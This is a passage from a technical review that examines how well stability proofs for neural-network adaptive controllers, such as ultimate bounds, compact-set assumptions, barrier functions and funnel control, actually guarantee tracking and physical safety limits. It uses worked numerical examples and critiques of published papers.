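The flights do not test the theorems as closely as they may seem to. In the theorem of Nino and colleagues, the ultimate bound is √(λ_φδ/(λ₁λ_V)), and the convergence rate λ_V must be smaller than half the leakage gain, which was one millionth in flight. If the disturbance and approximation error together come to 0.1 m/s², the gains used in flight guarantee a radius no smaller than 950, in a norm that mixes metres, metres per second and weights. The guaranteed convergence has a time constant of over a year. To meet the theorem's gain condition, ρ₀ would also have to stay below about 0.0003, which would make the network almost linear in its weights. The quadrotor tracked well, but the theorem does not explain why. A deployer who wanted a usable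 bound would need either much stronger leakage, which adds bias, or a proof that gives a tighter bound.

### Boundedness in probability

The last two designs have a weaker guarantee, UUB in probability, which means that the errors stay within a given radius with probability at least 1 − ϑ, where ϑ is the risk. The underlying model has Gaussian noise, so no finite disturbance bound D exists. The proof bounds the average rate of change of V instead of its actual rate.

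The plant without learning shows how this works. Replace its bounded disturbance by random noise:

dx = −2x dt + 0.2 dω

Here ω is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random noise. With V = x²/2, the average rate of change of V is −4V + 0.02. Long after the start, x therefore has a standard deviation of 0.1, and at any one moment

P(|x| ≥ b) ≤ 0.01/b².

For b = 0.5, the inequality allows a risk of 4%, but the true probability is below one in a million. The bound is this loose because it uses only the average of V.

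A small risk at each moment can add up to a large risk over a long run. In this plant, x first goes beyond 0.5 after roughly ten hours on average, and it is certain to pass any limit eventually. The transformer paper states its theorem for the largest excursion over all future time. That is too strong when the noise never fades, because the small plant above satisfies the conditions of the lemma behind the theorem but violates its conclusion. A certifier should read the stated risk as applying to a single moment and separately assess the risk over a whole flight or a year of operation.

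The guarantee is no more useful with the flight's numbers than with the residual network's. With the published gains and weight limit, the radius must be about 1,000 to bring the permanent part of the risk down to 1%, even with no noise and no approximation error. One four-minute flight with errors below 2 m cannot test a claim about a radius that large, although Akbari and colleagues describe the flight as validating the guarantee.

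*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* describes a related trade-off for noisy weight updates in general. Its stochastic version replaces the certificate for each trajectory with an energy balance for the probability distribution of the weights. That may be acceptable for a large fleet of controllers, but it gives less assurance to a patient connected to one of them.

### Driving the error to zero

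Some designs replace the ultimate bound with a proof that the tracking error goes to zero. Patil and colleagues do this by adding −σ_s sgn(e) to the command, a push of fixed size that always opposes the error. Near zero, ordinary feedback fades and this push does not, so it can overcome a persistent disturbance. Their proof requires

σ_s > ε̄ + Δ,

where ε̄ bounds the approximation error and Δ bounds the remainder of the expansion. Then dV/dt ≤ −σ_e‖e‖², where σ_e is the ordinary feedback gain, and the error converges to zero from any start in a permitted set. They need neither leakage nor projection, but the designer must know ε̄ and Δ to choose σ_s.

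The command has to switch infinitely fast at e = 0, which a real controller cannot do. Suppose the constant-push plant has perfect weights and a disturbance of at most 0.2, and its controller updates the command 50 times a second. A switching gain of 0.3 is enough to cover the disturbance. Each change of sign then moves the command by 0.6, and x can overshoot zero by about 0.01. If the gain also has to cover the remainder of 32 from the two-weight network, it rises above 32, each switch moves the command by more than 64, and x can overshoot by about 0.65. The single-weight controller with leakage kept the long-run error within 0.13, so in this case the stronger theorem comes with worse control. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and Emami and colleagues saw it in their quadrotor's motor commands.

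Patil and colleagues stress that the switching term is optional. They also simulated the residual network without it, using error-scaled leakage, and report an ultimate bound of 0.15. They raised the ordinary feedback gain from 2 to 20 for that run, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the switching term.

RISE, short for robust integral of the sign of the error, is a gentler alternative. It integrates the sign term before adding it to the command, so the command changes slope abruptly but never jumps. To prove convergence to zero, the designer needs a disturbance that varies smoothly and an integral gain β that satisfies

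β > max|ḋ| + max|d̈|/α,

where α is another feedback gain. For a gust of size 0.2 that oscillates at 10 radians per second, with α = 10, β must exceed 4. At 50 updates a second, the sign term then changes the command by only about 0.08 per update. However, β has to grow with the speed of the disturbance as well as its size, and a sudden impact or a jammed actuator breaks the smoothness assumption altogether.

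Matsuno and Cheah instead replace the jump in the sign function with a smooth curve near zero and prove that the error converges to a band whose width the designer chooses. To avoid expanding the whole network at once, they give each inner layer its own temporary output, which predicts the robot's velocity, and the update law trains the layer on the prediction error. The switching gains must still exceed constants that depend on the unknown ideal weights. They tried the controller on a UR5e industrial arm, using a network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons each.

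### Controllers trained on reward

All the controllers so far learn from the tracking error. An actor-critic controller, the form of reinforcement learning closest to adaptive control, learns from a reward or, equivalently, a cost. Its critic network estimates the total future cost from the current state, and its actor network chooses the command. The ideal weights describe the best possible controller instead of the plant's unknown dynamics.

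Take the unstable plant with w\* = 1, leave out the disturbance for now, and let the cost be the integral of x² + u². Optimal control theory gives a lowest future cost of px², with p = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, and the best command is u = −px. The critic estimates the cost as ĉx² and the actor issues u = −âx, so both ideal weights are 2.41. If the critic is right about the current actor, its estimate falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates. Any mismatch is the Bellman error:

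x² + u² + d(ĉx²)/dt = x²[1 + â² + 2ĉ(1 − â)]

The critic adjusts ĉ to shrink the square of this error, and the actor moves â towards ĉ. If they update in turn and â starts at 2, ĉ becomes 2.5, then 2.417, then 2.414. Online designs update both at once, and a UUB proof for such a design bounds the weight errors 2.41 − ĉ and 2.41 − â.

That proof requires assumptions that tracking controllers don't need. The Bellman error contains the factor x², so the critic receives less information as the plant settles. To keep the critic learning, designers assume persistent excitation and usually add exploration noise to the command. Akbari and colleagues point out that engineers choose this noise by rule of thumb and that it can destabilise the system.

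The actor also has to start with a command that stabilises the plant. If â starts at 0.5, the plant diverges and the true cost is infinite, yet the Bellman error is zero at ĉ = −1.25, a negative cost. Computing the Bellman error requires either a model of the plant or measurements of how x changes. The optimal cost function must be smooth enough for the critic to represent both it and its slope, and the learning rates must also stay within limits.

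Even if all of this holds, bounded weights do not imply a bounded state. In the tracking controller for the constant-push plant, the fixed feedback −kx keeps working while the network learns. In this actor-critic design, the actor is the only feedback. Write ã = 2.41 − â for its weight error and put the disturbance back:

dx/dt = −(1.41 − ã)x + d

With |d| ≤ 0.2, perfect weights keep x within 0.14 in the long run. A weight error of up to 1 raises this bound to 0.48, and an error of 1.4 raises it to 14. If the error exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41, the plant diverges. A theorem that gives an ultimate bound of 2 on the actor's weight error therefore does not rule out divergence. A proof can rule it out by including the optimal cost px² in the Lyapunov function V and showing that the weight errors stay small enough. It helps to check whether V contains x, because a proof with only weight errors in V has to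 assume that the state stays bounded.

The choice of cost can cause the same failure. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future costs, for example by a factor e^(−λt). The command that minimises the discounted cost stops stabilising this plant once λ reaches 2 per second. At λ = 3, the ideal actor weight is 0.62, and x grows by almost half every second. The discounted cost stays finite because the discount shrinks faster than x² grows. Both networks could therefore reach their ideal weights exactly while x grows without limit.

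## Does the proof establish that the plant stays where the network is accurate, or assume it?

The bounds for learning controllers all rely on a figure δ that limits the disturbance plus the approximation error at every state the plant visits. For the approximation error, designers usually justify that figure with a universal approximation theorem. In its usual form, the theorem guarantees that for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set Ω and any tolerance ε̄ > 0, some finite network satisfies

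|f(x) − W\*ᵀφ(x)| ≤ ε̄ for every x in Ω.

Ω is the approximation domain, which papers often call "the compact set" (compact means closed and bounded). The theorem puts no limit on the error outside Ω, and the same restriction applies to deep networks.

Outside Ω the error can be very large. A network whose last hidden layer consists of sigmoids (smooth step functions) has a bounded output, so it cannot approximate even f(x) = x over an unlimited range. *Composite learning adaptive backstepping control using neural networks with compact supports* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses bell-shaped functions that are exactly zero beyond a fixed distance from their centres. Far from all the centres the network's output is zero, so only the feedback counteracts the error.

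This can make a boundedness proof circular. The error bound holds if the state stays in Ω, and the proof that the state stays in Ω uses the error bound. *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (Sun and Zou, 2025) describes this as a dilemma in many published works, which prove that the state is bounded after assuming that it is.

Suppose that, in the running example, the constant push of 5 is correct only for |x| ≤ 1. Beyond x = 1 the plant adds a further push of 20(x − 1), like a reaction that speeds up above a certain temperature, and below x = −1 it does the same in the other direction. No measurement taken inside the domain would reveal this. With γ = 100 and a start from rest, x peaks below 0.5, so the extra push never acts. With γ = 10, x passes 1 after a third of a second, exceeds 10 before t = 0.7 seconds, and keeps growing. A proof that assumed δ = 0.2 everywhere would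 still give this second controller an ultimate bound of 1.64.

### Closing the circle with a level set

A correct proof uses the error bound only while the state is still in the domain. V is never smaller than x²/2, so V ≤ 1/2 implies |x| ≤ 1. Suppose that β/α is less than 1/2 and V starts below 1/2. If V ever reached 1/2, the state would be in the domain up to and including the first moment it did, so the inequality dV/dt ≤ −αV + β would hold and V would be falling at that moment. But V can't be falling when it has just risen to 1/2, so it never reaches 1/2 and the state never leaves the domain.

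The argument needs two conditions:

V(0) < 1/2 and β/α < 1/2

With γ = 100, β/α is 0.135. The weight starts at zero, so the initial weight error of 5 contributes 25/200 = 0.125 to V. That leaves 0.375 for x²/2, so the proof holds for initial states up to |x| = 0.87. In a simulation that starts at that limit, with d held at 0.2, x peaks at 0.93.

With γ = 10, the proof does not show that the plant stays in the region where the network is accurate, even if it starts at x = 0. The initial weight error alone makes V equal to 1.25, and β/α is 1.35. Starting from x = 0, the proof holds only for γ above 27, whereas in simulation the plant stays in the region for any γ above about 13.

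These figures use an ideal weight of W\* = 5, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who assumes only that W\* is at most 8 gets a smaller set of permitted starting states, up to |x| = 0.6. If the assumed limit is 10, no starting state is permitted.

Akbari and colleagues use the same V for their Langevin design and the same kind of argument, with a restricted set of starts and a condition on the gains. *Lyapunov-Based Physics-Informed Deep Neural Networks with Skew Symmetry Considerations* (2025) describes its permitted starts by a formula:

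‖ζ(t₀)‖ < √(β₁/β₂) χ

Here ζ stacks the tracking and weight errors, χ is the radius of the region that must contain them, and β₁ and β₂ are the smallest and largest coefficients in V. In the running example, with γ = 100 and χ = 1, the combined initial error would have to be below 0.1, but the weight error alone is 5. The level set allowed initial tracking errors up to 0.87 because it weights the two errors differently. A certifier may therefore be able to derive a useful set of initial conditions even when the set given in the theorem is too small.

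The transformer design of Akbari and colleagues also requires the state to stay in the domain for all time, which no proof can guarantee under persistent Gaussian noise.

### Local, semiglobal and global claims

The level-set proof for γ = 100 is local because it covers initial states in one particular region. A semiglobal result covers any bounded set of initial states, but the designer must choose the gains to suit that set. A global result covers every initial state with one choice of gains.

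Designers extend a local result to a semiglobal one by enlarging the domain and then retuning. In the plant with the hidden push, extending the domain to |x| ≤ 2 with the same one-weight network raises δ from 0.2 to 20.2. The proof works again if the feedback gain k rises to 11, more than five times its earlier value, and the learning rate γ rises to 1,100, eleven times its earlier value. It then covers initial states with |x| up to almost 2. A richer network could learn part of the extra push and reduce the need for feedback, but the designer would have to bound more ideal weights.

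Once a controller's gains are fixed, a semiglobal theorem therefore covers only one set of starting states, and the deployer needs to know which set. *A Dimension-Decomposed Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification in Quadrotor SE(3) Control* (2025) calls a result "almost globally" stable in a proposition that also requires the starting state to lie in a specified set, so that set is a better guide to what the proposition covers than the phrase "almost globally".

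Yu and Chen (2023), in *Event-Triggered Neural-Network Adaptive Control for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems*, claim only local tracking of a given reference, but they prove that there is a domain the state never leaves. They do this by showing that suitably designed networks can have ideal weights as small as required, which reduces the initial V. In the running example, replacing φ = 1 by φ = 5 cuts the ideal weight from 5 to 1, and the proof then holds at γ = 10 for starts up to 0.95. However, the network's output changes 25 times as fast for the same error, so in this example using the smaller weight amounts to raising the learning rate.

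Global stability results are rare for neural network controllers. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) considers a globally stabilising network unlikely when the training data come from a limited region, and holds that local stability over that region is mostly sufficient in practice. Relying on local stability is reasonable if something else keeps the plant in the region.

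### What published proofs do

Some researchers have directly studied whether a suitable domain exists. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2018) gave a condition for networks of bell-shaped functions in *Sufficient Condition for the Existence of the Compact Set*, and Zou, Ahn and Xiang (2020) took up the question in *Analysis on existence of compact set in neural network control for nonlinear systems*. By 2018, researchers had been publishing stability proofs for neural controllers for more than 25 years.

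One defence of assuming the domain is that physical limits and safety rules keep a real plant's state bounded anyway. Sun and Zou accept that such a bounded set usually exists in practice. But if mechanical stops define the domain, the network has to be accurate all the way to the stops, and δ has to cover that whole range. Many papers never state how large their domain is, so readers can't check whether δ covers it.

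Lutes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Online-Learning Deep Neuro-Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Controller for Model Free Control*, omit the step altogether. Their deep network learns the plant's entire dynamics online. The stability proof uses L = eᵀe, with no weights in it, and takes the network's total estimation error to be at most ε at all times. It follows that

dL/dt ≤ 2ε‖e‖ − 2λ₁‖e‖²,

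where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix. The tracking error therefore ends up within about ε/λ₁, and Lutes and colleagues conclude that the system is always stable if λ₁ is positive.

This is the D/k calculation for a controller that does not learn, with ε in place of D. Here ε has to bound the network's entire current error, which is far larger than the error that would remain with ideal weights. To justify this bound, Lutes and colleagues cite a theorem that each update lowers the training loss if the learning rate is small enough. But lowering the loss at one state does not limit the error at the next state the plant reaches.

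The general conclusion fails for the plant dx/dt = x + u with a reference of zero and a feedback gain of 0.5. The design caps every weight and uses sigmoids in the hidden layers, so the network's output can never exceed some number M. The closed loop is dx/dt = 0.5x − f̂(x), which diverges from any starting point beyond 2M even though λ₁ is positive. The theorem holds only conditionally. If the estimation error stays below ε, the tracking error settles to about ε/λ₁. The simulated robot arm tracked well for ten seconds, which suggests that the condition held on that run, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to hold on another.

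Other papers try to prove that the plant stays in the domain but make a mistake. In *Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory*, Inanc, Gurses and colleagues (2023) define a ball of tracking errors for which the plant is in its domain. They argue that the error cannot leave the ball because V decreases on the ball's boundary. But V also includes the weight errors, so it can decrease while the tracking error grows. In the running example, at x = 1 with Ŵ = 0 and d = 0.2, V falls at a rate of 1.8 while x moves outwards at 3.2. The paper's gain condition also has a sign error. If the domain has radius 3 and the reference model stays within 1, the ball has radius 2, but the condition would accept an error threshold of up to 4. In their simulations of a Boeing 747 model, they set two of the controller's gains to zero, although the theorem requires both to be positive.

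Pan and colleagues use a level set, but choose too high a level. They add the largest contribution to V allowed from the tracking error to the largest allowed from the weights. With a domain of |x| ≤ 1, a weight limit of 5 and γ = 100, their level would be 1.0 instead of 0.5, and a state with V below it could have |x| as large as 1.41, outside the domain. The designer can fix this by raising the learning rates, which their theorem allows. For starts within |x| ≤ 0.5, a γ above 133 would keep the initial V below 0.5 for any permitted weight.

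### High feedback gain

Stronger feedback shrinks the region in which the state can end up. *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controller for Strict Feedback Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses this to argue that a large enough feedback gain keeps the state in the domain where the network is accurate, if the state starts far enough inside it.

In the running example, raising k alone does not make the level-set proof work at γ = 10, because the initial weight error still puts V at 1.25. Raising k is enough if projection also keeps Ŵ between −10 and 10. The total push at the edge of the domain is then at most 15.2, so any k above 15.2 keeps x inside the domain at any learning rate, even if the network learns nothing.

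High gain can also destabilise the plant, as any gain above 16 did in Ioannou and Kokotovic's unstable plant with a small lag. In plants with several states, strong feedback can push one state out of the domain while it pulls another in. For example, a critically damped position controller, the fastest kind that does not overshoot, has two equal decay rates. If both are k and the plant starts at rest one unit from its target, its speed peaks at k/e, or about 0.37k. With k = 10 the peak is 3.7, which may be outside the range of speeds on which the network is accurate.

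### Feeding the network the desired state

Sun and Zou avoid the circle by giving the network the desired state x_d as its input instead of the actual state. They split the unknown function into two parts:

f(x) = f(x_d) + [f(x) − f(x_d)]

The network approximates only f(x_d). The designer chooses the reference x_d, so the network's input domain is known in advance and doesn't depend on what the plant does. Measurement noise also stays out of the network's input. Extra feedback must dominate the remaining difference, f(x) − f(x_d), which requires the designer to know a function that bounds this difference at every state the plant could reach. With that bound, the theorem holds from any bounded initial state, so the result is global.

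The controller in the running example is already of this type, because with a constant reference the network only has to learn the single number f(0) = 5. For the plant with the hidden push, the bounding function would have to be at least 20(|x| − 1) outside the domain. If the designer believed the factor was 10 and used γ = 10, the plant would still run away from a start at x = 2. The repair therefore assumes a bound on how the plant behaves outside the domain, instead of assuming that the plant stays inside it.

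The proof also has a gap when the strength of the command varies with the state. The Lyapunov function is then an integral along the plant's path, and the lemma meant to keep it positive applies only if that strength depends on the tracking error alone. For example, if the weighting factor in the integral is 1 while half the squared error rises from 0 to 1, then 2 while it falls back to 0.2, the integral is −0.6. This problem does not arise when the factor is constant, as in the running example.

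Designs that assume less about the plant get a weaker result. *Adaptive Feedforward Neural Network Control with an Optimized Hidden Node Distribution* (2020) also feeds desired signals to the network, but bounds the difference only for tracking errors within a limited set. Its stability result is semiglobal and requires sufficiently large gains. Patre, MacKunis and colleagues combined a network in the feedforward path with RISE feedback and also obtained semiglobal tracking, with an error that goes to zero.

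### A robust controller outside the domain

A third repair lets the plant leave the domain but hands control to a simpler controller when it does. In the running example, the designer could freeze the weight whenever |x| > 1 and command

u = −[6 + 20(|x| − 1)] sgn(x).

This outweighs the plant's push and the disturbance, so x moves back at a speed of at least 0.8. Because the weight is frozen, the weight error cannot change, so V falls as well. The usual inequality applies inside the domain. Together, these give ultimate boundedness from every initial condition, even with γ = 10. The handover depends only on x, which the controller measures, and not on the unknown weight error.

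The designer again needs a bound on the plant's behaviour outside the domain, but a crude one is enough, since an overestimate only makes the command stronger than necessary. The actuator must be able to deliver that command. An abrupt handover can also cause chattering at the edge of the domain, so a practical design would blend the two controllers over a band.

*A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Dynamic Physical Systems* (2020) describes a related scheme for discrete-time plants that switches between one linear robust adaptive controller and several neural ones, depending on which has been predicting the plant's output best. All signals stay bounded however the networks adjust their weights. This is attractive to a certifier because the safety argument no longer depends on the networks.

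### Choosing the domain another way

Some designs obtain the domain from a controller that already works. *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design* (2013) assumes an initial controller that stabilises the plant even with exploration noise. It finds a set that the plant never leaves under that controller without the noise, and uses this set as the domain. This suits actor-critic designs, which already need a stabilising initial controller. The domain must also be large enough for the controllers learned later.

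Over a limited time, the designer can make the region where the network must be accurate large enough to include every state the plant could reach. *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) does this for a fixed period and a limited command. If the plant is unstable, the region grows quickly as the period gets longer. For dx/dt = x + u + d, with a command of at most 5 and a disturbance of at most 0.2, a plant starting at zero can reach 8.9 in one second and about 115,000 in ten. UUB is a claim about all future time, so no fixed region of this kind would be enough.

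Wang and Wang, in *Towards stable neural network controllers*, instead map an unbounded range of states onto a bounded open set, which excludes its boundary. For example, z = x/(1 + |x|) maps the whole line onto the interval between −1 and 1. But f(x) = x then becomes z/(1 − |z|), which is unbounded near both ends, so no network with a bounded output can approximate it over the whole interval. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) shrinks an open set slightly to a compact one. For a controller that learns online, the designer would still have to prove that the state stays in the smaller set.

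## Does ultimate boundedness keep the plant inside its safety limits?

A plant's safe set is the set of states it must never leave, such as temperatures below a maximum or loads that a wing can bear. The physics of the plant determines this set, while the size of an ultimate bound depends on the gains, the disturbance and the ideal weights.

Suppose the running example has a safety limit of |x| ≤ 0.4. The settings are as before: a constant push of 5, k = 2, γ = 100, σ = 0.01, with x and Ŵ both starting at zero. The disturbance stays at 0.2. The closed loop is linear, so x has an exact formula:

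x(t) = 0.051 + e^(−1.5t)(0.513 sin 9.99t − 0.051 cos 9.99t)

The error peaks at about 0.46 after 0.15 seconds and then settles at about 0.05. It is above the limit of 0.4 for roughly a tenth of a second. The proven bound of 0.52 is correct, but it is about ten times the steady error and too large to certify that limit.

### Before the plant settles

The breach comes almost entirely from the initial weight error. Even without the disturbance, x reaches 0.44 before the weight adapts to the push. A furnace might tolerate a tenth of a second above its limit, but a structure at its breaking load might not.

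How long the system takes to reach the bound also matters. Jacklin (2008) objects in the NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a Lyapunov proof guarantees ultimate stability but not how fast the system gets there, and that a controller that learns too slowly may be useless. The first point is too strong for proofs that establish dV/dt ≤ −αV + β, which do give an arrival time, but the formula for that time contains the unknown ideal weights.

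### Constants that nobody knows

With these gains, the ultimate bound as a function of the ideal weight is

b = √(0.02 + 0.01W\*²).

The bound falls below 0.4 only if |W\*| is less than about 3.7. A designer who believes the push is at most 3 will calculate a bound of 0.33 and conclude the plant is safe. But the real push is 5, and the plant peaks at 0.46. The designer can see the mistake when the weight later settles near 5, but by then the plant has crossed the limit.

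### A small error in the wrong place

An ultimate bound limits how far the plant can eventually be from its reference, but the reference itself may be unsafe. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, simulate a mass on a spring whose commanded path runs into a circular pillar and stops inside it, so a controller with zero tracking error would hit the pillar.

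Even when the reference is safe, the region around it can extend past a safety limit. If a drug's target concentration is 1 and the ultimate bound is 2, the region includes negative concentrations, which are impossible. *Neural Network Adaptive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Nonnegative Dynamical Systems* (2008), whose applications include drug dosing, therefore proves separately that the errors are ultimately bounded and that the states never become negative. For the second proof, it uses network functions that are zero when the corresponding state is zero, so the network cannot push an empty compartment below zero. This restriction gives the network less freedom to approximate the plant and makes the ultimate bound more conservative.

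### Certifying the limit with a level set

The same Lyapunov function can certify a limit for all time if the designer starts from the limit and works backwards. V is never smaller than x²/2, so |x| can exceed 0.4 only if V exceeds 0.08. By the argument used for the approximation domain, V never exceeds 0.08 if

V(0) ≤ 0.08 and β/α < 0.08.

In the example, the two values are 0.125 and 0.135, so both conditions fail. The plant actually exceeds the limit, so a sharper proof would not help and the design has to change.

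Approximate prior knowledge of the push is enough to certify the safety limit. Suppose the designer expects the push to be about 3, starts Ŵ there, and makes the leakage pull Ŵ towards 3 instead of zero. The proof then contains W\* − 3 in place of W\*. V(0) drops to 0.02 and β/α to 0.03, and x stays within the limit for all time from any start up to |x| = 0.34. From x = 0, the actual peak is 0.19, and the certificate holds for any W\* within 3.7 of the guess.

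Fisher and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for plants with no disturbance, in which the unknown parameters lie in a known set. Projection keeps the estimates in that set and V never rises. For the one-weight plant without disturbance or leakage, this gives

|x(t)| ≤ √(x(0)² + M²/γ) for all t ≥ 0,

where M is the largest possible initial weight error. With γ = 100 and a start at zero, M must be at most 4 to meet the limit. A higher learning rate would relax this condition, though it can destabilise a real plant. For plants with several states, V weights the tracking errors by a matrix P, and the published formula leaves out a division by P's smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is below 1, the printed bound can be too small, so a certifier should derive it again from V.

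Designers can also add a penalty to V near the limit, as *Constrained Lyapunov Stabilization based on Gauss Variational Equations* (2026) does for spacecraft manoeuvres. The penalty, with weight q, is zero until the spacecraft comes within a margin ε of the limit, and it reaches qε²/2 at the limit. V never increases, so a spacecraft that starts with V below qε²/2 cannot reach the limit. When a disturbance can raise V, designers often use a penalty that becomes infinite at the limit.

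### Barrier Lyapunov functions

A barrier function, as *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (2026) defines it, is finite inside the limit and tends to infinity at the limit. For a limit of |x| < b, a common choice replaces x²/2 in the Lyapunov function with a logarithm:

V = ½ ln[b²/(b² − x²)] + W̃²/(2γ)

The update law changes to match, so that the weight-error term still cancels:

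dŴ/dt = γ[x/(b² − x²) − σŴ]

Differentiating V then gives

dV/dt = −x(kx − d)/(b² − x²) + σW̃Ŵ.

When |x| exceeds D/k (0.1 here), the first term is negative, and its magnitude grows without bound as |x| approaches b. V therefore stays finite and x never reaches the limit. The proof assumes that x starts inside the limit and that the disturbance is small enough for D/k < b. It does not require a bound on W\*, because the term for the weight's effect on x cancels.

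With b = 0.4 and γ = 16, the weight adapts to small errors as fast as it did before. If the leakage rate also stays the same, x peaks at about 0.35, but near the peak the weight changes about three times as fast as it did under the ordinary law.

This argument assumes continuous time and an actuator that can deliver any command. In a simulation where a computer updates the controller 50 times a second and calculates each weight from the previous measurement, x passes the limit of 0.4 after a tenth of a second. Beyond the limit, b² − x² is negative, so the update law changes the weight in the wrong direction. x ends up at about 4.4, worse than the 2.6 it would reach with learning switched off. Anyone implementing such a law has to decide what it should do outside the limit, a case that the proof excludes.

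Many real limits are asymmetric. A reactor may tolerate being 20 degrees too cold but only 5 degrees too hot. *On unified asymmetric barrier Lyapunov functions* (2026) covers symmetric and asymmetric limits with one function. Kamaldar (2026) notes in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* that barrier Lyapunov methods generally require backstepping, in which the designer builds the controller one state at a time. This makes them hard to add to an existing controller.

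### Prescribed performance

Prescribed performance control replaces the fixed limit with one that narrows over time. The designer chooses a funnel ρ(t) and requires

|e(t)| < ρ(t) for all t ≥ 0, with ρ(t) = (p − q)e^(−μt) + q.

The starting width p can be set to the safety limit, q is the final accuracy, and μ sets how fast the funnel narrows, so one inequality covers both the transient and the steady state.

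Mishra and Jagtap (2023), in *Approximation-free control for unknown systems with performance and input constraints*, achieve this without a network. For a plant with one state and one particular choice of their tuning constant, the command reduces to

u = −u_max e/ρ(t),

where u_max is the largest command the actuator can deliver. At the edge of the funnel the actuator is at full strength. The error must then shrink at least as fast as the funnel does, which in the running example requires

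u_max > 5.2 + μ(p − q).

With p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and μ = 1, the actuator must deliver more than 5.5. If the funnel narrows ten times as fast, the actuator must deliver more than 8.2. The general theorem has a similar condition for each state, and checking it requires knowing bounds on the plant's dynamics, the disturbance and the strength of the command. Mishra and Jagtap stress that a designer cannot choose the error limit and the actuator limit independently.

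With u_max = 6, the final feedback gain is 6/0.1 = 60, compared with k = 2 in the original design. A gain this high can be dangerous if the model omits a lag, as in Ioannou and Kokotovic's plant.

This guarantee holds without learning, so a network's role here is to improve performance. According to *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026), prescribed performance control and the closely related funnel control have inherent limitations because they use no model. The paper cites work in which an internal model markedly improved funnel control.

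Much recent work deals with actuators that are too weak for the funnel. In *Adaptive Prescribed Performance Trajectory Tracking for Uncertain Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), the funnel widens whenever the requested command exceeds the actuator's limit:

dρ/dt = −β_ρ(ρ − ρ_∞) + ℓ|u_requested − u_delivered|

Here β_ρ sets how quickly the funnel returns to its normal width ρ_∞, and ℓ sets how strongly it reacts to saturation. *An improved input-constrained funnel controller for nonlinear systems* (2025) similarly proves that the funnel returns to its prescribed shape exponentially fast once saturation ends.

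Widening the funnel is a reasonable compromise for tracking, but it gives up the safety guarantee. If the actuator in the running example can deliver only 5 against a push of 5.2, x drifts upwards at 0.2 per second. The funnel can widen to contain the error while x passes 0.4. When a paper reports that the error stayed within the funnel, a certifier still needs to check whether the funnel stayed within the safe set.

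*Prescribed Performance Control of Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Input Constraints* (2025) keeps the funnel fixed and cannot ensure the bound if its feasibility conditions fail. In that case, it suggests either applying the maximum command to try to recover or gradually reducing the effort. *Output Feedback Adaptive Performance Control* (2026) gives sufficient conditions on the actuator limits for avoiding saturation. A deployer with a hard limit needs to check such conditions against the actual actuator.

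### Adaptive control barrier functions

A control barrier function works as a filter on the command. The designer describes the safe set by a function h(x) that is positive inside it and zero at its edge, and then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The plant may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. The filter passes the controller's command unchanged if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

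For the upper limit in the running example, h = 0.4 − x. With α(h) = ah, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(0.4 − x) − W\* − d.

The filter cannot evaluate the right-hand side because it contains W\*, so a robust filter uses the worst case. If the designer knows only that the push lies between 0 and 8, the filter has to use 8.2 for the last two terms. With a = 20, it keeps x below 0.25 whatever the network does. The plant cannot use the range between 0.25 and 0.4 because the designer doesn't know that the push is only 5.

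If the filter is too cautious, there can be no command that satisfies both safety limits. With a = 10 and x = 0, the upper limit requires u ≤ −4.2 and the lower limit requires u ≥ −3.8, which is impossible, even though u = −5 would hold the plant almost still.

While the filter overrides the network, the plant doesn't receive the command −Ŵ, so the weight-error term in the boundedness proof no longer cancels. In this example, leakage still keeps Ŵ from growing beyond 40 as long as |x| ≤ 0.4. For other networks, the designer has to check separately that the weights stay bounded.

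In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) separate the filter from the learning. Their controller learns an optimal command online, while a guarding controller enforces the barrier condition however well or badly the learning goes. They accept that the combined command is no longer optimal. Their plant also lacks full state measurements, so the filter needs a bound on the state-estimation error. Such bounds usually assume that the state stays in a known set, which is what the filter is meant to ensure. To avoid this circularity, they first design a controller that keeps the state in a larger set whatever the error bound is, then calculate the bound on that larger set.

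Adaptive control barrier functions use online learning to recover the space that a robust filter gives up. Kamaldar replaces the worst-case push in the filter with the current estimate. To stay safe while the estimate is wrong, the update law includes the barrier itself. For the upper limit in the running example, this part of the law is

dŴ/dt = Γ/[h(1 + h)],

where Γ is a learning rate. As x nears the limit, the estimated push rises ever faster, and the filter demands a stronger opposing command. The full law also contains terms that drive the state towards its target and reduce prediction errors.

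The corresponding energy function is the sum of −ln[h/(1 + h)], a stability term and the squared parameter error. It would be infinite at the safety limit, and Kamaldar shows that it cannot become infinite in finite time. A separate theorem establishes ultimate boundedness under extra conditions on the gains.

Kamaldar tested the design on a simulated car that follows another with unknown drag. The adaptive filter kept the car at least 0.17 m more than the required following distance away, while a robust filter kept it at least 2.81 m more. Over the 100-second run, the average margins were 0.53 m and 6.27 m. In a second simulation, of a drone flying through a 0.4 m gap in a crosswind, the robust filter failed to find a solution.

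The smaller margin improves efficiency only if the model is right. Suppose in the running example Γ is 1, the estimate starts at zero, and the barrier term alone drives the learning. If the controller issues no command until the filter requires one, x comes within a millionth of the limit. The theorem still holds, but no real sensor could resolve that margin.

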